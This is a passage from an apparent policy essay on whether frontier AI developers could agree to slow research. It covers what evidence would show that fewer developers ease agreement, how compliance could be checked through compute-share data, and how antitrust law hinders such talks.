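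Better evidence would be an agreement that became possible only after a developer left. Suppose five developers negotiated a limit on research, one refused to sign and then closed because of its costs, and the other four signed the same limit within months. Having fewer developers would probably have helped. Minutes of the negotiations could show whether the departed developer had been the obstacle or whether a new accident had changed the others' minds.

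Researchers would also have to check that the developers kept the agreement, and release dates would not show this reliably. In Gan's model, halving every developer's research share from 50% to 25% lengthens an 18-month takeoff period by only about four months. A chip shortage or a government order like those of summer 2026 could easily cause a delay of that size. Evaluators inside the companies could instead compare the share of computing each developer used for research before and after it signed. If that share fell at all of them at about the same time, and stayed low even when chips were plentiful, they would probably be keeping the agreement.

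Antitrust law makes the absence of an agreement on the pace of development hard to interpret. Lawyers have good reason to discourage the Accord's signers from discussing pace when they meet, so the companies might never discuss a limit that all of them would accept. Until Congress or the competition authorities allow them to negotiate one, nobody can tell whether five developers are too many to agree.
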